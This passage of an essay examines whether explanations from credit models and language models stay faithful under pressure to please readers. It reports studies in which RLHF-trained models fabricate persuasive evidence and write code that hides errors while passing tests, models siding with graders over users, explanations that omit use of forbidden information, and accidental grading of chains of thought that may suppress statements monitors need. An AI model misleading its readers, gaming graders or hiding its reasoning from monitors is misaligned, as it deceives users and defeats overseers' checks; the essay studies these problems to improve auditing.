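Choosing on acceptability is therefore worse than choosing at random when the covariance of *F* with *F* + *B* is negative. If *F* has a standard deviation of 1, this happens when the correlation between *F* and *B* times the standard deviation of *B* is below −1. Appeal must vary more than faithfulness and have a fairly strong negative correlation with it. If both conditions hold, choosing from more candidates lowers the expected *F*, from −0.4 with 10 candidates to −0.9 with 1,000.

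Adding *F* and *B* is generous to the examiner because it counts faithfulness in full even if nobody has tested the explanation. When Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the steps that mattered in a chain of thought, the models did very badly on correct answers. Someone who only reads an explanation may therefore give faithfulness little weight, while someone who tests it against the model can give faithfulness a lot. The table shows the expected *F* of the chosen explanation when acceptability is *wF* + *B*, where *w* is the weight given to faithfulness.

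| Weight on faithfulness (*w*) | Appeal independent of faithfulness | Appeal opposed to faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reader can't detect it) | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| 1 | 1.8 | −0.7 |
| 2 (reader tests for it) | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Any negative correlation does harm when the weight is zero, but when the weight is 2, the same true, unappealing explanations are usually chosen. These numbers are invented, and the formula is exact only for normal distributions. What counts as drift also depends on what the lender would have sent otherwise. Even the 1.8 is a loss compared with the lender's most faithful explanation, though it is a large gain over an ordinary first draft.

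### Choosing among methods

A lender may really have 100 candidate explanations to choose from. The German Credit dataset is a standard set of loan records with 20 facts about each borrower. For a common type of complex model trained on it, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. The lender can therefore cherry-pick, but all the explanations are true, so *F* hardly varies among them, and choosing by appeal can't lower it much.

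Feature attribution carries more risk because some methods are much better than others, as LIME's poor results in FinRegLab's tests showed. Drift would occur if a lender switched from SHAP to LIME because LIME's lists looked more harmless. Its notices would then be less faithful, even if it calculated every number correctly.

Bordt and colleagues make the stronger claim that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision, so an outsider can't contest an explanation by pointing to the correct one. They accept, however, that simple checks can rule out unreasonable explanation methods, and a notice is still false if it names a factor the model never used, whichever method produced it.

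They also argue that people have a reason to explain themselves truthfully when they will deal with each other again and can test what they hear. A rejected applicant often deals with the lender only once and has no way to test the notice. An examiner deals with the lender repeatedly and could give it a reason to be truthful by testing notices against the model.

Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can run the model to ignore the lender's explanations and look for problems such as discrimination directly. That seems right for discrimination. But US law also requires the lender's notices to applicants to be accurate, and an examiner can check that only by comparing them with the model.

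*ExpProof* (2025) proposes a partial remedy for cases where a lender won't reveal its model. The lender commits in advance to one model and one explanation method, then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each explanation. The proof lets outsiders confirm, without seeing the model, that the lender followed the method. This would prevent the lender from switching methods after seeing an awkward result. However, the lender could still commit to a method that produces flattering explanations, and a correctly calculated LIME explanation may still be a poor one.

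### Fitting approved wording

There is less evidence about wording. FICO's list of standard phrases came without any test of faithfulness. When Agarwal and colleagues told language models to comply with ECOA, some decisions changed along with the reasons. Neither Blattner and Spiess's tests nor the CFPB's 2025 findings on car lenders compare a lender's notices from before and after regulators put pressure on it.

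A lender could make that comparison from its own files. It would take a sample of old rejections and the version of the model that made them. For each rejection, it would write one notice under its old procedures and one under the procedures it adopted after an examination. It would then take each stated reason, change the related inputs in the applicant's favor, and record how much the predicted risk fell. The model and the decisions would be the same, so any difference would come from how the lender chose and worded its reasons. Lenders must keep notices for 25 months, so they should still have those from early 2025, before the CFPB withdrew its circulars on complex models.

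Examiners who demand validation should make the stated reasons more faithful to the model, but examiners who only look for familiar phrases could make them less faithful.

### Training on a reader's approval

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model right more often or just more convincing. It is the best-known experiment on training for approval, but it is now two years old and used small models.

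In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. The model chose between two possible answers and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other task, ten computing students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The researchers trained the question-answering model once with ratings from a public chatbot-comparison site and once with ratings of similar arguments.

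| Task and source of reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised approval of the models' outputs but hardly made them more likely to be correct. If correctness takes the place of *F* in the earlier calculation, this suggests a covariance near zero rather than a negative one.

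The figures for wrong answers bear more directly on the drift hypothesis. Wen and colleagues calculated them only from cases that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so the model must have chosen the same wrong answer both times and changed only its argument. People approved the new argument far more often. Both the untrained and trained models made up evidence, but the untrained model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model's could include persuasive statistics.

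When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the effect depended on what was rewarded. But the researchers did not test whether the arguments were faithful, that is, whether they described how the model had reached its answer. Correctness is a separate property, since a model can faithfully explain how it reached a wrong answer.

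The programming results would also worry an engineer. After training, the model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and some passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the untrained model's mistake was in a separate, clearly labelled function, where a reader could find it quickly. The trained model's program passed the student's tests even though it failed far more of the official tests than the untrained model's program did.

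Newer evidence suggests that models learn to do what their graders want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. If a grader rewards explanations for how they look, a model like this has an incentive to write explanations that look good to the grader.

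In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested whether explanations were faithful. They gave small language models information, such as the solution to a maths problem, and told them not to use it. If an answer changed when they removed the information, the answer had probably depended on it. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model had used the information to reach the expected answer but the explanation left this out.

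An automatic judge that saw only the text tended to prefer responses that didn't admit breaking the rule. Faithful explanations were therefore less likely to be preferred, as in the worse case of the calculation. For one model, training on the judge's preferences raised the share of unfaithful explanations in six of eight comparisons and lowered it in the other two. The largest increase was from 14% to 25%.

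The researchers then told the judge when an answer had probably depended on the forbidden information. Training with this better-informed judge produced fewer unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons. This is fairly good evidence that rewarding a reader's approval does less damage when the reader can see what drove the answer. However, training also changed the answers, which makes it harder to isolate drift in the explanations. The informed judge could penalise any use of the forbidden information, so some of the improvement may have come from models no longer using it rather than from explanations that disclosed its use.

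### When graders saw the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that direct pressure on a model's chain of thought, such as rewarding it for looking good, might make it reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had accidentally applied some of this pressure.

In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that a technical error had given its reward code access to the model's chains of thought in about 8% of training episodes (single attempts at a task). The error affected only office tasks, tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

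The report also describes a less direct source of pressure. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. The earliest of these had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer could therefore stop rewarding models for leaving out such content and still pass the habit on to new models.

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety group Redwood Research lists two other incidents. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, and graders saw Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided how much it wanted to avoid this. Redwood thinks inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the 8% error. The chance of missing it would have been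 about 1 in 4,000, but the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. Redwood adds that Anthropic's safety case didn't rely much on the reasoning, so these incidents may not be typical of how carefully the company handles more important safeguards.

Redwood Research also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI later scanned its past training runs and found a similar fault. Some of its graders, which are language models that score outputs, had seen the reasoning of recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes these findings and assesses OpenAI's investigation.

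OpenAI concluded that the fault was unlikely to have done much harm. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and a test of how much a monitor can learn from the models' reasoning gave fairly constant results throughout the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that test, but it didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

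The reviewer mostly agreed, writing that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a troubling goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the penalty would fall on 15 in every million of all attempts, probably too few to show up in an average score. But training runs are so large that the model might still learn to leave such statements out. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed statements of this kind at roughly 3%. That is low, but an auditor would particularly want to see them.

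How convincing the investigation is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. The reviewer found it very reasonable if the missing details favour OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI had reported selectively. Bordt and colleagues raise the same problem about lenders, which also supply explanations while having an interest in the outcome.

Pressure from the outside reviewer also made OpenAI's explanation more informative. The first draft left out facts that the reviewer needed to judge its main claims, and OpenAI added answers to the most important questions.

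Neither disclosure is strong evidence for or against drift. Both companies applied the pressure by accident, and neither has published a comparison of how faithfully a model explains its answers with and without the exposure. Redwood Research also thinks other causes may matter more, including ordinary training on final answers, which can change how a model writes its reasoning even if no grader sees that reasoning.

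### Rewarding accuracy instead

Pressure to win approval can also make explanations more faithful. When examiners told car lenders to validate their reasons, a notice became acceptable only if the lender had tested it against its model. Developers can build a similar test into training.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two small models for mentioning a factor if, and only if, it had changed their answer. In one example, they ask why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When they add that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy. If the added word had not changed the answer, a faithful explanation should leave it out.

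The researchers measured faithfulness as the correlation between whether a factor changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that always or never mentions the factor scores zero. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B both scored close to zero. When the added factor was someone's opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer was A, training raised their scores to 0.664 and 0.607 respectively. If the factor changed the answer in half of the cases, and explanations wrongly mentioned it as often as they wrongly omitted it, a score of 0.664 would mean that about 83% of the explanations were right.

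The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but it mostly didn't carry over to new kinds of factor. Llama scored only 0.178 on opinions after training on inserted words, and Qwen showed no such transfer. So an auditor couldn't assume that a model trained to report the influence of a teacher's opinion would also report the influence of an applicant's religion.

In another experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a factor had changed their decision. The models got much better at this, but when asked for an explanation, they often still wrote that the factor had made no difference. Only rewarding the explanations themselves fixed this.

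Before training, the researchers labeled which factors mattered to the models' decisions. They didn't update these labels as the models changed, so some of the improvement may come from the decisions shifting to fit the old labels. The explanations also became shorter, perhaps because a model that writes less has fewer chances to mention something irrelevant. Nobody measured whether readers liked the new explanations, so the study shows that a developer can train for faithfulness, but not whether this makes explanations more or less acceptable.

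Any such training also depends on its measure of faithfulness. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls its training examples "pseudo-faithful" because truly faithful explanations weren't available. The examples are explanations that should score better on faithfulness tests than the models' own. Since different measures of faithfulness can give different results, an auditor should test a model with a measure it wasn't trained on.

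Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for a more general approach, which they call training for *self-consistency*. Developers usually score each output separately. Pres and colleagues would also score whether related outputs fit together, including whether a model behaves as it says it does. In symbols, the developer maximises

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's adjustable numbers and *L* is the usual training objective. The consistency score *φ* is, for example, 0 when the outputs fit together and −1 when they don't, and *λ* sets how much consistency counts. To check a chain of thought, the developer changes the factor described in it as decisive and sees whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies.

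A developer can make a model's explanations match its behaviour by changing either one. Suppose a model rejects an applicant because of their religion but writes that their debts were too high. Training could teach it to report that religion mattered, or to ignore religion and decide based on the debts. Either would make the explanation faithful, but only the second would make the decision legal. The first would still help an engineer see what to fix.

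Pres and colleagues present an argument, not a new experiment, and discuss several objections to it. A model could become consistent by growing so cautious that it never says anything it might contradict, so they keep the usual objective in the formula. Too much consistency could also hurt performance on tasks where the right answer depends on context. Finally, a model that always agrees with its users, and says that it does, is perfectly consistent, and they cite evidence that consistency training can make a sycophantic model more sycophantic.

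## Can one document serve auditors and engineers?

A bank could give its examiners and its engineers the same file on a model, or it could write a different document for each. Which works better depends on what each group does with the information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves a reader's decision. An evaluator lists the actions open to the reader, the facts the reader is unsure of, and a score for each combination of action and fact. The explanation's value is how much it raises the reader's average score.

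Two of their examples correspond to the engineer and the auditor. In the debugging example, a developer doesn't know the correct answers for a set of new cases and acts by changing the model. The developer's score is the changed model's accuracy on those cases. This is close to the engineer's test described earlier. In the auditing example, a researcher doesn't know which bias in the training data made a language model misbehave. The researcher acts by naming a bias, and scores 1 if it is the right one and 0 if not.

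The same explanation can be much more useful in one of the two examples than in the other. An explanation that names the bias earns the auditor a perfect score, but it might not help an engineer who can't tell which training examples to remove. An engineer might also raise the model's accuracy by trial and error without learning anything an auditor could use.

### Why a full record should beat any summary

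Guo and colleagues calculate what an ideal reader could gain from a document. This reader knows how likely each possible fact is, given what the document contains, and always picks the best action. The reader's average score is

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid v\big]\Big]$$

Here *V* is the document and *v* is its contents in a particular case. The action is *a*, the unknown fact is *s*, and *u*(*a*,*s*) is the score for that action and fact. The document's value is *R* minus the score the reader would get without it.

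If a bank writes a summary using only its full technical record, an ideal reader who has the record could write the same summary. The record is therefore at least as useful as the summary for any decision. Guo and colleagues prove a version of this for explanations computed from a model's inputs and output. An ideal reader who already has the inputs and output gains nothing from the explanation.

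Two summaries of the same record have no such ranking, because one may be better for the auditor's decision and the other for the engineer's. The argument therefore supports keeping one record for everybody, but not one summary.

Suppose an examiner has to decide whether to order a full review of a lender's rejection notices, which have a 20% chance of being false. A review costs $30,000, and catching false notices is worth $100,000. Without any document, the examiner shouldn't order the review, because its expected benefit is only $20,000.

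If the lender's record always shows whether the notices are false, the examiner orders a review only when they are. That gains $70,000 in the fifth of cases where the notices are false, so the record is worth $14,000. A one-page summary shows only whether the lender tested its notices. Suppose every lender with accurate notices tested them, and half of the lenders with false notices also did, but with a poor test. The examiner then reviews only lenders that ran no test and catches half of the false notices, so the summary is worth $7,000.

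### Real readers and writers

The ideal reader has unlimited time, but an examiner does not. If reading the record costs $10,000 in staff time and reading the summary costs $1,000, the record's net value falls to $4,000 and the summary's to $6,000. The examiner should read the summary, even though the record contains more information.

Real readers also miss useful information in explanations. In a task adapted from an auditing experiment by Anthropic researchers, Guo and colleagues trained two small language models, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. Another language model, standing in for a human reader, had to work out which kind of model it was looking at. As an explanation, it saw between one and five of that model's most important internal features, which a separate tool had extracted. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but the reader's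 accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five, far less than an ideal reader's would have. Because the reader was not a person, the result is only suggestive.

Guo and colleagues describe two ways a reader can fall short. A misinformed reader gets a blurred version of the evidence, and a summary can help by making the important parts easier to see. A misoptimizing reader draws the right conclusion but doesn't reliably choose the best action. A clearer account of the model won't help this reader much, but a recommendation might help more.

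An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned, so measuring its value by people's decisions has a drawback. A reanalysis of an older experiment bears this out. People tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI model. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. An unfaithful explanation may be fine for spotting fake reviews, but a rejection notice has to be accurate even if a false one would help the applicant just as much.

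The ideal reader can also see the whole record, whereas a firm may withhold parts of it to protect trade secrets. The argument also treats the record as fixed, although the people who write it know who will read it and may change what they write. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI developers limit auditors' access partly because it could expose poor performance or weak risk management, which could damage the developers' reputation or make them legally liable.

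A firm with that fear might put no more in the record than in the summary. In the example, the record would then be worth $7,000 and still cost $10,000 to read. The engineers would lose too, because they rely on the same record to find faults. This seems to me the most serious of the three problems, since neither more staff nor a confidentiality agreement can recover information that nobody wrote down.

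### Use a model that needs no explaining

One option is to use only models simple enough for auditors and engineers to follow directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of this view. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), cites Rudin's 2019 article for the point that methods like LIME and SHAP can be unfaithful to the models they explain. If the model is a short scorecard, nobody needs such a method, and the auditor and the engineer can read the same document.

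The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less well. In Blattner and Spiess's tests with FinRegLab, a logistic regression had an AUC of 0.820, and the researchers' best complex model, which combined many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.871. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Out of 1,000 such pairs, the complex model would rank about 51 more correctly.

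Those figures overstate the cost of simplicity, because the logistic regression used 44 inputs and the tree model 652. A small neural network that used the same 44 inputs scored only 0.802, so a more complex type of model didn't help by itself. (The researchers tuned that network by hand, and a better one might have done more.)

Companies in the study also built six models. One was designed to be easy to interpret and used 20 inputs. Another was a tree model constrained so that, for most inputs, a higher value could push the risk in only one direction. The published scores aren't matched to models, but the lowest of the six was 0.844 and the next lowest was 0.863. So the interpretable model and the constrained one each closed at least 47% of the gap, and at least one of them closed 84% or more. This is good evidence that constraints can lower a model's score only slightly, though a tree model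 with 192 inputs is hardly self-explanatory, even with constraints.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so even the 20-input model would be too much for a reader to keep in mind as a whole. An engineer can still work through it piece by piece, and an examiner can check one applicant's points, but neither would find a data fault that way. A scorecard would have made the same error with the missing balances in the earlier example as the bank's complex model did.

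Supervisors already keep models simple in some areas. In *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021), staff at three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities described how they used and judged AI models. Models for setting a bank's capital were mostly logistic regressions, because the rules made it hard to get anything else approved. A new model had to run alongside the old one for at least three years, and the first bank to try a new method could expect to wait at least another year and a half for approval. Kuiper and colleagues suggest that banks may be waiting to hear what supervisors will allow while supervisors wait to see what banks build.

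Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would relax such rules somewhat. They think regulators may need to accept complex models that are hard to explain but perform better, if banks manage the risks. For capital calculations, regulators could limit these models to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for the resulting capital. The paper also describes a compromise from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, in which a firm uses complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. This could suit a lender well, since it would decide with the scorecard and its engineers would investigate the cases where the complex model disagreed.

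### Keep one record and write several views

If the model has to be complex, the firm could keep one technical record and derive a separate view from it for each reader. The examiner would get the model's tests and limits, the engineer would get the whole record, and the applicant would get a few reasons for the decision.

Kuiper and colleagues' interviews suggest why a bank shouldn't simply write what it thinks the supervisor wants. The researchers listed ten kinds of information that could support an explanation, including the reasons for a particular outcome, the training data, the model's accuracy, the development process and the people accountable. They asked supervisors which kinds they considered relevant, and asked banks which kinds they thought supervisors would choose. The questions covered the use of AI in consumer credit, credit risk and money laundering detection.

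The supervisors marked all ten as relevant for every use. Of the five responses from banks, two marked all or nearly all of them, two marked six, and one marked four. The banks that marked six or fewer all thought supervisors didn't need the reasons for a particular outcome.

The study covered only 21 employees, and the supervisors may have asked for everything because asking took them no effort. Kuiper and colleagues add that the bank staff may have understood the regulations differently. But such a misunderstanding would make a separately written document wrong or incomplete. With a shared record, the supervisor could ask for the missing part, and the bank would already have it.

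Separate views make sense because the readers have different needs. The insurance supervisors expect auditors and supervisors to need more comprehensive technical information than policyholders, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary of their guidance. Sometimes readers should also see less so that they can't game the model. One Dutch bank hid the details of its mortgage model from the employees who used it for this reason.

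Somebody still has to decide what goes into each view, and that person may leave out the embarrassing parts. A firm can reduce this risk by setting rules for what each view must include before it knows the results, as the EU does with its documentation form for general-purpose models.

A bank that bought its model from someone else is harder to help. If the supplier won't hand over the record, the bank can't derive views from it. In a British survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a firm must not treat a third-party model as fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it.

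### OpenAI's two versions of the reasoning

A shared record may also make engineers less candid. If they know an examiner will read parts of their notes, they may start writing for the examiner. OpenAI faced a similar problem with its models' chains of thought, and chose to keep the record separate from what it shows users.

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the raw text. OpenAI wanted to monitor the raw text for signs of trouble, so it didn't want to train the model to make its reasoning comply with company policy or please users. It also didn't want to show users reasoning that hadn't had such training. A summary could be made polite and safe without changing the raw reasoning. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as another reason for hiding the raw text.

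This is a sensible design if drift is a real danger, because it applies the pressure for approval to a text that nobody uses to diagnose the model. But it works only if the company keeps the summary and the hidden reasoning apart internally, and OpenAI later exposed the reasoning of recent models to some of its graders by accident. Users can't check a summary against the hidden reasoning, but an outside auditor with access to both could do so with only a random sample.

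A bank could copy the arrangement. Its engineers would keep their own bug reports and test logs, its compliance staff would use these to write the examiner's document, and the examiner could ask to see some of the originals. To encourage candour, the examiner could be more lenient about faults the engineers had recorded and were fixing than about faults they had left out. The engineers would still feel some pressure because the examiner might read their records, but less than if they were writing the examiner's document themselves.

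### Give auditors tools aimed at the conflict of interest

In all three approaches so far, the auditor reads what the firm provides. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, instead ask which few facts about a model a regulator should demand if the regulator can't take in the whole model.

In their mathematical model, a lender builds a complex scoring formula that suits its own interests. The regulator wants something slightly different, such as a smaller gap in approval rates between racial groups, but can see only a simple description of the formula, made by fitting a linear regression to the lender's scores with a handful of variables. The regulator sets the coefficients the regression must have. The lender then chooses whichever formula it prefers that meets this requirement, so it keeps full control over everything the description leaves out.

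Most explanation tools try to describe as much of a model's behaviour as possible. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess show that this is generally the wrong choice for a regulator. Write *f* for the lender's preferred formula, *g* for the regulator's, and *x*ₛ for the variables in a description *S*. A general-purpose tool picks the variables that best explain the lender's scores, while the best tool for the regulator picks those that best explain the disagreement:

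$$\text{general: }\min_{S,\,\beta}\mathbb{E}\big[(f-x_S^\top\beta)^2\big]\qquad\text{targeted: }\min_{S,\,\beta}\mathbb{E}\big[(f-g-x_S^\top\beta)^2\big]$$

In one example, the lender's formula is based on whether an applicant has defaulted before and whether they have a credit line secured on their home. The credit line is a good sign in a healthy economy but a bad sign in a downturn. The lender goes by its average effect, while the regulator worries about downturns and wants the credit line to count against the applicant.

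Suppose half of applicants have defaulted before, 30% have the credit line, and the two facts typically affect the score equally. Past default varies more between applicants, so a general-purpose tool reports how the formula uses past default. That description can be perfectly accurate, but the lender and the regulator already agree about past default. The regulator learns nothing about how the formula uses the credit line, and the lender can keep treating it as a good sign.

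The researchers also work out when a regulator should insist on a simple model instead. When the regulator and the lender want different predictions for the same applicant, a simple model is better for the regulator only if their disagreement is harder to describe than the regulator's ideal formula. If they only care about different groups of applicants, a simple model creates a conflict because it can't fit every group well, while a flexible model can give each applicant the most accurate prediction, which suits both sides.

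They tested the idea on about 300,000 credit records of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's complex model used 518 variables, and the regulator's description used five. Applicants were approved if their predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%. The table shows the gap in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants, along with the model's average squared error in predicting repayment.

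| Lender's model | Approval gap | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no regulation | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
| Complex, general description | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted description | 0.0 points | 0.1031 |

Both kinds of regulation produced a smaller gap and less error than the simple model did. But the targeted description eliminated 57% of the complex model's accuracy advantage over the simple one. The general description alone cut the gap to 0.9 points, which was most of the reduction.

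Targeting mattered even less in a second test, where the regulator cared about accuracy in a downturn. The error in a downturn was 0.1778 without regulation, 0.1564 with the general description and 0.1555 with the targeted one. The benefit of targeting was modest in these data, although the theory that targeting is better seems sound.

The regulator in this model also knows how borrowers behave, what its own ideal formula would be, and where its interests conflict with the lender's, all of which a real examiner has to guess. A tool aimed at a suspected conflict may easily miss a fault that serves nobody's interests, like the missing balances, so it can't replace the engineers' record. Since the 2026 rule removed the effects test, federal examiners have also had less reason to look at gaps in approval rates, which is where this tool worked best.

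Supervisors could also build their own general tools. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* (2025), run with regulators in Hong Kong and the UK, is developing a prototype that would let supervisors independently examine banks' AI models, including their fairness and robustness. Banks would still be responsible for explaining their models.

### Give auditors the engineers' access

Which document to write would matter much less if auditors could examine everything engineers can. Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. *White-box* access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings and retrain it. With *outside-the-box* access, the auditor can see information about how the developer built and uses the system, including its code, training data and internal test results.

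One example is an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' political views. With black-box access, the auditor can try many conversations and report that none showed pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's internal activity differs between users who say they are conservative and those who say they are liberal. If nothing inside the model distinguishes them, that is much stronger evidence that it won't treat them differently. If something does, the auditor knows only that the model could pander, and has to test further.

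For many ordinary faults, outside-the-box access would be more useful than access to the model's internals. An auditor who had every number inside the bank's credit model still couldn't tell that its code had turned missing balances into zeros. They would need the code and the original files from the credit bureau.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access. Such access is cheap, works on any kind of model, and gives concrete evidence of how the system behaves in practice, whereas documents can describe a system that no longer exists. But the evidence covers only the inputs that the auditor tried. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

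Developers worry about leaks, and Casper and colleagues offer three kinds of protection. Auditors could run tests on the developer's servers through an interface that never releases the model. They could work at the developer's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Auditors who reveal secrets could also face penalties under contracts and laws, as they do in financial auditing. These measures address theft fairly well but do nothing about the fear of liability, because the auditor's job is to find the problems that developers fear.

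Auditors also need the skills and time to use their access. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that regulators must train staff to evaluate AI models, and a bank examiner who has a week for each lender won't have time to read source code. For most examinations, a good summary and the right to run the model on cases the examiner chooses would probably be more useful than full access. Full access makes sense when those tests reveal something the documents don't explain.

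### Does the summary still match the record?

Most of these arrangements include a summary, so an auditor needs ways to check whether it still matches the full record.

The simplest way to check a summary is to make it again. Someone who didn't write it takes the record, follows the firm's written rules and compares the result with the original. For a rejection notice, the bank would rerun the stored version of the model on the stored application, with the same reference applicant and the same list of phrases. If the reasons differ, either somebody edited the notice or the bank no longer knows how it produced the notice. This check can't reveal whether the rules are bad.

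An auditor should also compare the summary and the record in both directions. Tracing each statement in the summary back to the record will catch false statements. To catch omissions, the auditor has to pick out the record's most serious findings and look for them in the summary. Only this second comparison would have caught the omission that Simula found in the summary of Anthropic's Fable 5 card.

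An auditor can also change a copy of the record and have the firm's staff write the summary again without knowing what changed. If the auditor replaces a passed safety test with a failed one and the summary stays the same, the summary doesn't depend on that test. A summary made of standard phrases will often fail this check even though every sentence in it is true. The check also works on software that writes summaries automatically, and it takes much less effort there, so the auditor can make hundreds of changes.

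Models also change, so each summary should identify the version of the model and the record it describes. When the bank retrains the model, it should repeat the checks, even if the summary still looks right.

None of this establishes that the summary contains enough for the reader's decision. Guo and colleagues' approach suggests a way to test this. The evaluator prepares files on 40 models, 20 of them with a planted fault, and randomly assigns auditors to read either the summaries or the full records. Each auditor decides which models to investigate further. If readers of the records catch 16 faults and readers of the summaries catch 15, with about the same number of false alarms, the summaries are good enough for that decision. If readers of the summaries catch only six, the firm needs to put more in the summaries. The evaluator should then repeat the experiment with engineers and score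 them on whether they can repair the faults.
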